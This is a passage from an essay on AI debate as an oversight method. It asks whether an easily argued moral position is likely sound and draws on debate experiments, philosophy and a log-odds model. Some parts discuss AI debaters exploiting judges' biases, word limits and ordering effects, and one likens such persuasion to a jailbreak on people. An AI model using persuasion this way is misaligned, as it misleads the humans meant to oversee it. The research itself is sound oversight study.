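The two groups' starting accuracies are also surprisingly close, so a sceptical outlook on the pandemic evidently did not lead people to the wrong answer on most of these questions. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and a person who trusts masks in general might well hesitate over that. Comparing mainstream and sceptical judges is therefore a weaker test of prior belief than one would expect from the labels.

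Judges' confidence in their first answer is more informative. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. The researchers repeated the experiment with claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the repeat does not show how people with strong views on the climate would respond.

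People can also start with a strong belief because they have heard a trusted AI system's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, point out that experiments on debate usually compare it with an adviser that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments as showing that debate beats a single adviser under that condition. A real assistant gives its own best answer, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test with human judges in which any oversight method has beaten a leading AI model that gives its best answer.

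Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting freely with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The chats were not debates, but the result encouraged research on similar methods. In 399 attempts to answer factual exam questions with the model's help, people who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best.

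People could produce this pattern by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. Someone who does this will often score higher than both an unaided person and the model, without ever catching the model in a mistake. But the data do not prove that people did this, because harder questions may also have led to longer chats. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, the length of the chat made no difference.

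In their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so participants would have done as well by always agreeing with it. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

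Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several rounds, where an opponent has a reason to point out the contradiction to the judge. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, half got a free chat plus one round of arguments for each answer, and the rest got only the chat. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, while the model alone scored 75%, so even people who saw the arguments would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. The charity's trustees get about the same amount of argument in the 200-word debate, with one short speech per side.

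### From facts to moral premises

The human results seem to follow a pattern when sorted by how well a judge could check the debaters' claims. The last column shows the true side's log-odds of winning, calculated from final accuracy.

| Study | Support for the debaters' claims | Right without debate | Right after debate | Log-odds for the true side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 1.99 |
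| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Cited sources | 63% | 70% | 0.85 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | The debaters' word | 41% | 58% | 0.31 |

The table fits an explanation that the ten-topic study gives for its own results, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to change an existing belief. But three studies with different questions, debaters and judges cannot establish a trend, and the gains from debate do not follow the same order as the final scores. Presentation also matters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changing the presentation while keeping the evidence fixed moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

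In the charity debate, only the forecast of deaths prevented resembles these questions, because a debater could support it with trial results. A judge who doubts that a death in eight years is as bad as a death this month will rely on their own sense of what matters, which may be the same sense of urgency that made Hanna's case attractive. A debater can answer a false factual claim with evidence from outside the debate, but a moral premise often rests on the intuition that the debaters are arguing about.

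This contrast can be overstated, because judges can check some moral arguments without any outside source. If a trustee thinks that a lifeguard should leave one swimmer to save five, but also that numbers never matter when somebody nearby needs help, a debater can point out the conflict and the trustee can see it. As in the trolley problem, though, the trustee could resolve the conflict by giving up either belief. Logic and programming problems are the closest equivalent with known answers, since everything the judge needs is on the page. According to the ten-topic study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped on such tasks only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody knows how to establish that an AI system is better than the trustees at telling moral right from wrong.

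The 88% accuracy that people reached in the experiment by Khan and colleagues is probably close to a best case for moral debate. The experiment kept only questions on which all informed readers agreed. The charity's choice would not qualify, because people who know all the facts still disagree about it. Soundness may therefore contribute much less to the advantage in moral debates than it did in the experiment, so the ease gap may decide the verdict more often.

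Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters is also hard to transfer to moral debates. Suppose Hanna's lead over the vaccination programme grew as both debaters improved. This might be because better debaters bring out the better reasons, as they did for the true answers about the stories, or because they get more out of the judge's sympathy for a child nearby. Khan and colleagues could rule out the second kind of explanation only because they knew which answers were true.

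The ten-topic study left out subjective questions for this reason. It notes that people often hold their strongest beliefs on polarised topics, which may have no agreed truth to score those beliefs against. Debate might well change the beliefs, but the change would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. If 13 of 36 trustees who favoured Hanna switched to the vaccines after a debate, an experimenter could record the same movement as in the science debates but would not know whether it was a correction.

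## Is an easily defended moral position more likely to be sound?

If sound moral positions are usually easier to argue, the position that wins a debate is probably the better one, and correcting for ease of argument would throw away good evidence. Aristotle thought roughly that sound positions are easier to argue, though Plato gave reasons to doubt it.

### The case for trusting the winner

Aristotle claimed in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and better is, generally speaking, "always easier to prove and more likely to persuade". He thought people have enough natural capacity for truth and usually reach it. When a court decided wrongly, he blamed the advocates on the better side. In the model's terms, he attributed bad verdicts to the skill difference, which a side swap removes. He might therefore have read the 84.5% agreement in the experiment by Carro and colleagues as a sign that the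 judge kept finding the better answer.

Aristotle also conceded that some audiences will not learn even from a speaker with exact knowledge, so the speaker has to argue from principles they already accept. That is a handicap when the better position depends on a principle the audience rejects. In the charity debate, if the judge thinks a death in eight years matters less than a death this month, the debater for the vaccines has no accepted principle to argue from.

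The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a weaker claim in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric, because a tobacco company can hire a good film-maker as easily as a health agency can. But he claims this asymmetry only when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he says may never happen. He also says that truth is a weak signal and that debate works slowly, on one person at a time. A 200-word speech about Hanna mixes logic with rhetoric, and only the logic should help the sounder side.

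Alexander gives no figure for the advantage, but if it is small, a single verdict is very weak evidence. Suppose the sounder side wins 52% of debates. One verdict then raises a neutral observer's confidence in the winner from 50% to 52%. To reach 95%, the observer would need to see one side get 37 wins ahead, which would take about 830 debates on average.

Those debates would also have to be independent. Alexander compares people looking for truth to a thousand observers at different points in a hurricane, whose errors cancel when they average their readings. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If every judge feels the same pull towards the child down the street, averaging a thousand verdicts will reduce random error but won't remove that pull.

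In a later essay, Alexander asked whether the asymmetry might sometimes be reversed, so that rational debate leads people away from the right answer. He was writing about traditions that work although their followers cannot explain why. A standard example is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that some Amazonian peoples process for several days to remove cyanide. A cook who skips the later steps may be slowly poisoned for years without noticing. The traditional position would be hard to argue in a debate, because the cook could point to the extra work and the lack of visible harm, while an elder could say only that people had always done it the long way.

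### A doctor before a jury of children

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before children, or men as foolish as children, over which of them understands wholesome food. He concludes that the doctor would starve. Later he predicts that if anyone took him to court, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook would complain that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has given them plenty of nice things. Socrates says the doctor could answer only that he did it all for their health, and the children would shout him down.

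The doctor loses because the children can feel the pain but don't understand how it could do them good. His answer fits in one sentence, so he doesn't lose because his argument has too many steps. He also can't expose a lie, because he really did cut and burn them.

Plato tells the reader which man is the doctor, but in a moral debate each side can accuse the other of being the cook. The debater for the vaccines might say that Hanna's story panders to soft-hearted trustees. Hanna's debater might answer that a table of deaths prevented flatters trustees who like to think of themselves as rational.

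Plato's *Apology* recounts the trial at which an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death. The jury convicts him, though thirty votes the other way would have acquitted him. Socrates then tells the jurors that he could have convinced them if Athens, like some other places, gave capital cases several days. As it is, he says, "it is not easy to rid you of great prejudices in a short time".

If Socrates was right about his own trial, longer debates should produce different verdicts. The children would probably convict the doctor even after a week of speeches, so that case would need different judges. Earlier in the dialogue, Gorgias concedes that an orator persuades better than a doctor only before people who don't know medicine. It is easy to say who knows medicine, but trustees who wanted better judges would have to decide whether nurses, economists or philosophers know more about what they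 owe to Hanna, which is part of what the debate is about.

### When a win counts as evidence

The log-odds model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that, across many moral questions, the soundness part m and the ease gap g vary independently around zero along bell curves with standard deviations σ_m and σ_g, which measure their typical sizes. For a position with a known advantage v = m + g:

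best estimate of m = v·σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_g²)

chance that the position is sounder = Φ(v·σ_m / (σ_g·√(σ_m² + σ_g²)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table uses σ_m = 1 and v = 1.30, so the position wins about 79% of debates between equal debaters.

| Typical size of the ease gap (σ_g) | Best estimate of m | Chance that the position is sounder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 99% |
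| 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 53% |

In every row of the table, a win is some evidence that a position is sound, so Aristotle's claim holds as long as how easy a position is to argue is unrelated to how sound it is. But when ease of arguing varies four times as much as soundness, a position that wins 79% of its debates is barely more likely than its rival to be sounder.

Winning a debate can be evidence against a position if easily defended positions tend to be less sound. With σ_g at 2, this happens when the correlation between m and g falls below −0.5. The doctor's trial shows how such a correlation could arise, since the treatment that helps the children also hurts them. Moral positions that require sacrifices from the judge may likewise be harder to defend. Nobody has estimated σ_m for moral questions, because that would require knowing which positions are sound.

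### Intuitions as evidence

The political philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives more reason to trust an easily defended position. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) explains that the method begins with a person's moral judgments and a plausible theory that fits most of them. Where they conflict, the person revises either the theory or the judgment until the two agree. The judgments play much the same role as observations in science. A position that fits many of a judge's convictions is easier to argue before that judge, and on this method it is also better supported. Some of what looks like bias from prior belief would then be part of the method.

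However, Rawls meant considered judgments, which exclude those people make in haste, while upset, or with something to gain. A trustee's first reaction to Hanna's story might survive reflection, but 200 words give the trustee little chance to find out.

Singer rejects the comparison with science. He argues that a scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory is about what people ought to do, so it could conflict with every common intuition and still be the best theory available. His main example is the difference between diverting the trolley and pushing someone off the footbridge. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues had scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in areas linked to emotion when the harm was up close. Singer argues that for most of human evolution people could attack each other only at close range,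 so they developed a strong reaction against doing that, but not against harming someone by throwing a railway switch. If that is why people judge the two cases differently, he sees no point in looking for a moral principle that justifies the difference. He concludes that one should push the person off the footbridge.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, likens emotional reactions to a camera's automatic setting and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, and argues that people should rely more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. This implies that the trustees should discount Hanna's immediate appeal, since human instincts did not develop for comparing forecasts of deaths among strangers. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, and it is hard to apply to the charity. The trustees are deciding whether to rescue a sick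 neighbour, which is one of the most familiar moral problems, but they are also dividing a budget between a neighbour and a statistical forecast, which is a new one.

The philosopher Selim Berker replies to Singer and Greene in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), first by questioning the evidence. Singer relied on a finding that people who approved of pushing took longer to answer, as though they had reasoned their way past an emotion. But the comparison included cases that almost everyone condemned immediately, which made disapproval look faster. When Greene and colleagues left those cases out, they found no reliable difference in response times.

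The evolutionary argument also threatens Singer's own starting point, that five deaths are worse than one. He describes this as a rational intuition that does not seem to come from our evolutionary past. Berker finds that hard to believe, since evolution presumably also gave people the capacity for this judgment, directly or indirectly, just as it gave them the capacity for mathematics. Philosophers who have worked out the evolutionary argument more carefully reach much broader conclusions. Richard Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified, and Sharon Street concludes that all value judgments would be unjustified if values were facts independent of us. Neither conclusion supports favoring the vaccines over Hanna.

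Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument, which is that physical closeness is morally irrelevant and so an intuition that responds to it deserves no trust. This argument doesn't depend on brain scans or evolution, but its premise that closeness is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition. A deontologist can answer that adding up deaths ignores the morally relevant fact that each victim is a separate person with one life. The two sides are then back to comparing intuitions.

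Singer anticipated part of this problem. He admits that it is hard to specify what a rational basis for a moral judgment would be, but thinks it is worth trying because he sees no other way to avoid moral scepticism. He also accepts that a "wide" reflective equilibrium could take his argument into account, since people can reflect on where their intuitions came from. But he objects that a method loose enough to allow people to reject every ordinary moral belief is close to vacuous. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* takes a middle position, giving intuitions a modest role without abandoning reflective equilibrium.

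Berker also argues that psychologists can show that a mental shortcut misleads people about probability because the psychologists know the right answers. Without known right answers in ethics, calling an emotional reaction an unreliable shortcut assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Calling Hanna's advantage a bias has the same problem.

A debunking argument is stronger when both debaters would agree that the influence it points to is irrelevant. Neither would claim that speaking second makes a position sounder, so a judge can discount that effect without taking a side. The judge can't do the same with nearness, because Hanna's debater is arguing that it matters.

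### What makes a position sound

Moral realists hold that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, the judge's role is to detect those facts, and even an endless debate could leave everyone convinced of something false. The ease of defending a position would then be evidence that it is sound only if human reactions tended to match the moral facts. Ronzoni and Valentini (2010) argue that people cannot assume their intuitions are authoritative, because they don't know whether those intuitions reflect an independent moral reality. They propose combining reflective equilibrium with a requirement that people be able to justify principles to one another.

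The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes this kind of justification the test of validity. In his account, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion open to all, where anyone may question any claim and nobody is under pressure. The charity debate fails most of these conditions. The infants cannot take part, nobody has invited their parents, and the judge may have no chance to question a premise. The debaters are also trying to win rather than to reach an understanding, which Habermas calls strategic action.

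Other philosophers hold that the sound position is the one a person would endorse after full reflection. The OpenAI essay on social scientists uses a similar stand-in for the correct answer. A trustee who has read 400 words has not reflected fully, and may not have noticed that the two positions disagree about the value of later deaths.

If soundness depends on ideal discussion or full reflection, a position that still persuaded people once they had heard everything, under the right conditions, would be sound by definition. Aristotle's claim could therefore be true of an ideal discussion but false of the charity debate. If judges changed their verdicts after a week's thought, that would suggest the debate differed from an ideal discussion, though on a realist view their new verdicts might be less accurate.

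The full-reflection account of soundness, however, creates a problem for the log-odds model. The nurses and the health economists started from different convictions, so they might still disagree however long they reflected. If soundness is relative to the person in this way, it may differ between the two panels. A difference between their verdicts could then come from m, whereas on the other accounts it has to come from the ease gap.

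### Positions that were once hard to argue

History seems to offer a way to test whether easily defended moral positions are more likely to be sound. Around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He argued that the partners gave each other pleasure and caused nobody pain, and he answered the supposed harms, such as a fall in population, one by one. He did not publish the essay, which first appeared in full in 1978. In his notes, he remarked that anyone who discussed the subject without rage would seem to have condemned himself.

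The core of Bentham's argument, that consenting adults were harming nobody, fits in one sentence. But his readers were already certain he was wrong and might have ruined him for saying it. Most people in Britain now accept his conclusion, and a debater could easily defend it in 200 words.

Bentham also defended proposals whose failure few people now regret. In 1797 and 1798 he published a plan for a private company to run 250 workhouses with room for half a million poor people. The company would have had the power to seize beggars and would have profited from the labour of children raised in its care. He supported the plan with pages of calculations, but Parliament never adopted it.

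William and Paul Paddock's 1967 book *Famine 1975!* makes an argument closer to the charity's choice. The brothers argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries it could not save, among which they included India. They reasoned that food aid would let the population grow beyond what later harvests could feed, and that the resulting famine would kill more people than the aid had saved. As with the case for the vaccines, accepting this argument meant turning away from someone in need now to help more people later. A reader who recoiled from it might have struggled to find the faulty step, which was the forecast. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within about four years, and the predicted famine did not come.

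Someone could list a dozen reformers like Bentham to show that ease misleads, and an opponent could list a dozen schemes like the Paddocks', but neither list would be much evidence because each author would have chosen the cases after seeing how they turned out. A list of vindicated reformers shows that some sound positions were once hard to argue. The trustees need to know what share of hard-to-argue positions are sound. If 1,000 such positions were in circulation in 1785 and only 20 were sound, a historian could fill a book with those 20, but someone who believed whatever was hard to argue would have been wrong 98% of the time. The historian would also need the same figure for easily argued positions. Ease was strong evidence of soundness in 1785 if 60% of those positions were sound, but evidence against it if only 1% were.

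Present opinion is also a doubtful standard for judging which moral positions are sound. People call Bentham right because they agree with him, and arguments about harm and liberty may have spread for reasons other than soundness, which is consistent with the polling research. If ease of argument helped his view win, its victory cannot be independent evidence that easily argued positions tend to be sound. The Indian harvests provide an independent check on the Paddocks' forecast, but not on the moral question of when one may abandon the hungry.

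If Bentham's position is as sound now as it was in 1785, the large change in how easily a debater could win with it must have come from the ease gap. This follows whether or not Bentham was right, because either his contemporaries found a sound position far too hard to accept, or people today find an unsound one far too easy to accept. This one case doesn't show how often this happens, or how large the gap is for a typical moral question.

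### Can debate handle philosophy?

In 2025, Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving discussed online whether AI debate could work for questions that people have not learned to answer reliably. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory. Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and was working at the UK's AI Security Institute, where researchers had sketched an argument that debate could help make an AI system safe. They assumed that human judges would give good answers.

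Dai worried that debate would present judges with kinds of question they had never considered. He wrote that people seem to deal with new kinds of question by doing philosophy, which is slow, so a judge without enough time might give a confused answer. A debater might even find an unfamiliar argument that gets past a person's usual safeguards, as a jailbreak does with an AI model.

Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He suggested debate protocols that would report uncertainty when a question was too different from those people usually get right. Researchers could also turn parts of a subject into formal theories, which would reduce the number of judgments people had to make. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory of a philosophical problem is correct. He gave the example of decision theory, where proposals had looked good at first and then turned out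 to be flawed.

Dai also worried that human philosophy is path dependent. People tend to accept wrong arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so their final views may depend on which arguments they heard first. He pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to analytic philosophers who disagree strongly and rarely change their minds. He hoped that people could make progress collectively if left to themselves, but he thought the process was too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. Two AI systems trained to persuade a judge would put a great deal of pressure on that process.

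Irving replied that imperfect theories can be useful if people know where they stop working. Newtonian physics is wrong, but it gives good answers to a wide range of problems, and physicists saw signs of its limits long before they had relativity or quantum theory. Similarly, an AI system might understand a better theory that it could not convey to people through debate, but still be able to convince them not to trust their current theory on a particular question. They could then leave that question open and use the system's help on others.

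Irving acknowledged that people would then be unable to use the better theory. His approach would fail if success required that theory, for example in a contest between AI systems where it gave one of them a decisive edge. Dai objected that using Newtonian physics to answer every physics question would be disastrous, especially if an adversary could exploit the errors. He also thought decision theory was in a more confusing state than Irving's analogy suggested.

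The analogy with Newton's theory is harder to apply to ethics, because physicists found the limits of that theory by measurement, while people notice the limits of a moral theory when it conflicts with their intuitions, and they disagree about how far to trust those. For example, the principle that one should save the most lives seems to break down in the Transplant case, and a debater could warn the judge not to rely on it there. Singer's argument about the footbridge suggests instead that the principle holds and the reaction against the killing is mistaken. A losing debater could also claim that almost any moral question lies beyond the limits of the opponent's theory.

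Path dependence would also undermine the idea that a sound position is whatever a person would endorse after full reflection. One trustee might hear Hanna's case first and another the case for the vaccines. If this order would leave them with different views however long they reflected, full reflection does not lead to a single answer.

Another participant in the discussion argued that ethics has no ground truth, so people can only weigh their intuitions against each other and find out what they want to do. They agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered that a separate problem from getting debate to work. The charity's trustees can't easily separate the two problems, because reading the debate may be all the deliberating they do before they spend the money.

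## Can the advantage be measured and subtracted?

If the charity's trustees knew how much the ease gap favoured Hanna's side, they could subtract it from her side's lead and attribute the rest to the soundness of her position. Researchers can measure the whole position advantage fairly easily, and parts of the ease gap. But nobody has found a way to measure the whole ease gap without first assuming something about which moral positions are sound.

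### What a side swap measures

Suppose position A, paying for Hanna's treatment, wins 90% of debates when the stronger of two debaters argues it and 65% when the weaker one does, with speaking order balanced. In the log-odds model, these win rates correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and 0.62. Their mean, 1.41, is A's position advantage, and half their difference, 0.79, is the skill effect. If the debaters were equally skilled, A would win about 80% of the time.

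The estimate needs many debates. With 100 in each arrangement, the 95% interval for that 80% runs from about 74% to 86%. With 20 in each, it runs from 63% to 91%. AI debaters can easily produce hundreds of debates, but the debates must not be near-copies of one another.

The calculation also assumes that a debater's skill helps equally on both sides. If the stronger debater has a talent for arguing A in particular, worth 0.4 in log-odds, the calculation adds half of that, 0.2, to A's measured advantage. Testing more debaters would reveal talents that only one or two of them have, but it would not help if all the available models argued A better than B because they had learned from similar text.

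### How debating tournaments separate side from skill

Human tournaments rarely repeat a debate with the sides exchanged, so analysts adjust for skill in other ways. In the *Monash Debating Review*, the Canadian debating champion Paul-Erik Veel analysed 188 rounds of a tournament at McGill University in January 2006. The government team, which proposes a topic and argues for it, won 43.6% of them. Veel estimated each team's skill from its scores in other rounds and adjusted for several other factors, including whether the government had saved an extra minute for its final speech. After these adjustments, he found no statistically significant disadvantage for the government.

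The government side may still have been at a disadvantage. When Veel adjusted only for skill, he estimated that the government would win about 44% of rounds between equal teams, almost the same as the raw figure. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 52%, so 188 rounds were too few to distinguish a fair contest from a very unfair one. Government teams also chose their own topics, so the result concerns a role rather than a position. They lost more than half the time even though they presumably picked topics they expected to win.

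Separating the effect of a role from the effect of a position requires results from many debates on the same topic. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, assembled a public dataset of collegiate Lincoln–Douglas debates, which are one-on-one, and used it to test for side bias over twelve years, both overall and on particular topics. An overall bias would mean that supporting a resolution is easier or harder than opposing it, whatever the resolution proposes. A bias on one topic is closer to a position advantage.

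Most tournaments produce far fewer results per topic. At the 2015 Australasian championships, according to *Motion Statistics*, teams defending tax evasion in corrupt states won 8 debates and lost 14. That is a disadvantage of 0.56 in log-odds, but 22 coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time.

Teams at these championships can also veto a motion, which gives a rough idea of which side they expect to struggle. Eight teams due to defend tax evasion vetoed that motion, compared with three on the other side, which was consistent with the results. *Motion Statistics* for 2022 lists vetoes from two affirmative and six negative teams on a motion about university strikes, but the negative side won 10 of the 14 debates. The negative teams may have misjudged the motion, or the ones that would have lost may have vetoed it.

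On moral motions, the judges' politics may matter as much as the topic. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech University thesis, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and survey responses. Eusebius McKaiser, a political analyst and former competitor, argues in the *Monash Debating Review* that judges expect more proof of conservative positions on moral and social questions. He thinks economic motions are roughly balanced. He relies on his own experience, not on win rates.

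One of his stories shows how far an advantage can depend on the audience. A student he was training in Qatar told him that her school had debated whether to legalise prostitution "in the West". When he asked why the motion didn't say the Middle East, she answered that the side in favour would then have had no arguments and would have lost.

### AI advocates before AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested AI advocates and judges on real legal disputes. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so each case had already divided competent lawyers. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then randomly paired arguments by different models and presented each pair to AI judges in 20 set-ups, which produced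 24,000 verdicts.

*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article in the Irish *Law Society Gazette*, explains that each advocate was equally likely to represent either side, so a judge's preference for one side of a case could not make an advocate look better than it was. Random assignment balances out this preference across many debates, just as swapping sides balances it out for one pair of debaters.

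The choice of advocate made a large difference. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to sway than the ones tested, because finding out would mean experimenting on them.

The side an advocate argued also affected the verdict. One party won significantly more often in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases, depending on the judge and on what the advocates had been shown. Each judge gave about 40 verdicts per case in each version of the experiment, so a party had to win about 27 of them for its advantage to be statistically significant. The test would often have missed smaller advantages.

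These cases were hard, unlike many of the questions that Carro and colleagues used, so the judges' preferences are less likely to come from obvious answers. Prior belief is a better explanation, since each judge gave its most common answer to a case between 71% and 97% of the time when Suttle and Lillis provided only the facts and the legal question.

But models that answered consistently did not always keep their answer after reading an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, gave its usual answer 97% of the time and switched in only 11% of trials after reading such an argument. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode gave its usual answer 94% of the time but switched in 93% of trials. Prior belief could therefore explain most of Claude's preferences for one party, but it explains Qwen's less well.

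Order may also explain some of the preferences. In the main experiment, the party that had won the real case always came first. When Suttle and Lillis later reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in some of the trials, between 11% and 58% of the verdicts flipped.

GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting flipped more than any other judge. It had also seemed the hardest to persuade, since stronger advocates won only 58% or 59% of the time before it. Yet it switched in 82% of trials when it read a single argument against its first answer. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and was answering partly at random. Random answers pull every win rate towards 50%, including that of an easily argued position, so A and B may do equally well before a poor judge even if they differ greatly in how easy they are to argue.

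### Why more debates don't reveal the ease gap

A judge who keeps choosing the same party may be responding to the merits of its case or to the simplicity of its argument. In the charity debate, A's advantage of 1.41 could come entirely from being sounder, or A could be less sound by 0.60 but easier to argue by 2.01. Both possibilities would produce the same win rates.

The ambiguity remains however many debates the researchers run. Let m be the soundness part of A's advantage and g_f the ease gap in format f, where the format includes the word limit and the judge. Then, with speaking order balanced:

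log-odds that A wins in format f = skill difference + m + g_f

Subtracting any number c from m and adding it to g_f in every format leaves the sum unchanged, so every predicted win rate stays the same, whichever debaters take part. If c is larger than m, B is the sounder position under the new description. We therefore cannot tell from any set of win rates which description is right.

This change does not affect the difference between two formats' ease gaps, because c cancels out. This difference is the part experiments can measure.

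A more detailed statistical model does not solve the problem. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) models 118 debates using both the debaters' language and a hidden persuasive strength for each topic they raised. Such a model can separate content from style, which a count of wins cannot. But persuasive strength still measures what wins over an audience, so a topic could score high because it supplies a good reason or because listeners already find it appealing.

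### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose A's win rate between equal debaters falls from 80% to 65% when the word limit rises from 200 to 2,000. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.62. A's soundness hasn't changed, so 0.77 of its original advantage came from the short format. The full ease gap at 200 words is larger than 0.77 if A is still easier to argue at 2,000 words, and smaller if B is easier to argue at that length.

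Longer turns may bring distortions of their own. A judge who lost track of the argument and guessed in half of the long debates would also lower A's win rate from 80% to 65%. Swapping sides at both lengths would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| A's win rate | With the stronger debater | With the weaker debater |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 90% | 65% |
| 2,000 words, if A's advantage falls by 0.77 | 80% | 46% |
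| 2,000 words, if the judge guesses half the time | 70% | 58% |

Guessing shrinks the skill effect along with A's advantage, so the two win rates move closer together.

Debaters can also use extra words to list more points, and judges differ in how they respond. In the legal experiment, the side with more separate arguments won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged in reasoning mode, but 43% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro judged with its smaller reasoning allowance. The two judges' verdicts might therefore lead to different estimates of how much a word limit hurts the case for the vaccination programme, even if the long argument for it is equally clear to both.

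Experimenters could vary names and images in the same way. For the charity debate, they might run four versions, with Hanna either named or called "a child" and one of the infants in the vaccination programme either named or unnamed. If naming Hanna helps A as much as naming the infant helps B, the effect probably comes from vividness. If naming Hanna helps more, judges may be responding to the fact that she is a real person whom the trustees could meet, while the infant is only an example, and that difference may bear on soundness. A photograph of Hanna would raise the same question.

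Researchers can also change only the judge. In the debating study *comparing experienced judges and lay judges*, experienced and lay panels independently decided the same 20 debates, and their choices of winner were correlated. A moral version could show one set of charity debates to the nurses and the health economists. If A's advantage were 1.8 before the nurses and 0.4 before the economists, the ease gap would have to differ by 1.4 between the two groups, unless soundness depends on who is judging.

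AI judges can disagree sharply about the same material. In the legal experiment, Magistral Small and Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode received identical prompts. In one version, Magistral significantly favoured the second party in eight of the 15 cases and Qwen significantly favoured the first party in nine, so they must have favoured opposite parties in at least two. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, Magistral still tended to choose whichever party came second, and Qwen whichever came first, regardless of the merits. The disagreement may therefore have had little to do with law.

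The measured effects don't necessarily add up to the total advantage. A name might help Hanna a great deal in a 200-word debate but hardly at all in a 2,000-word one, where the judge has much more to think about. An experimenter who measured both effects at 200 words and added them would then count some of the ease gap twice. It is safer to change the features together as well as separately. Even then, the remaining advantage would still combine soundness with the effects of any features the experimenter did not think to change.

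### Calibration on surprising truths

When questions have known answers, experimenters can choose debates in which the correct position is harder to argue. For example, the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday is slightly better than even, though most people guess that the chance is much lower. The debater for the wrong answer can point out that 23 birthdays cover only about 6% of the year, while the debater for the right answer has to explain that 23 people form 253 pairs and that a match in any one pair is enough.

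An experimenter could collect many such questions, along with others whose true answers seem obvious, and measure the true side's advantage in each group. If intuition helps the true side in the second group as much as it hurts that side in the first, the average of the two advantages is the effect of being true, and half their difference is the effect of being intuitive.

The human science debates allow a rough test of the method, with judges grouped by their general beliefs instead of questions grouped as obvious or surprising. The true side's advantage was 0.86 with one group of judges and −0.22 with the other. The average, 0.32, estimates the effect of truth, and half the difference, 0.54, estimates the effect of prior belief, so prior belief mattered more. With only 92 judges, the 95% interval for the effect of prior belief runs from about 0.1 to 1.0.

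If intuition helps Hanna's side by the same 0.54, subtracting it from 1.41 leaves 0.87. The trustees would then treat A's 80% win rate as about 70%, and would still consider A the sounder position. Subtracting the top of the interval instead would lower A's rate to about 61%.

Nobody has tested whether the result carries over from science to morality, so 0.54 could be too small or too large a correction. It would be too small if intuition has more influence in moral debates, where B's debater has no fact like Concorde to mention. It would be too large if the feeling that the trustees owe something to a neighbour is a good reason, unlike the belief about supersonic aircraft, which was false. Subtracting 0.54 would then remove some of the advantage A has because its position is sound.

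Experimenters could at least check whether the correction works across different subjects with known answers. They could estimate the effect of intuition from probability puzzles and use it to predict the results of debates about history or medicine. If intuition were worth 0.3 in one subject and 1.5 in another, the trustees would have no reason to choose either figure. If it were about the same everywhere, using it for the charity's choice would be more reasonable, but still a guess, because the test would have covered only subjects with known answers.

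### A handicap for the easier position

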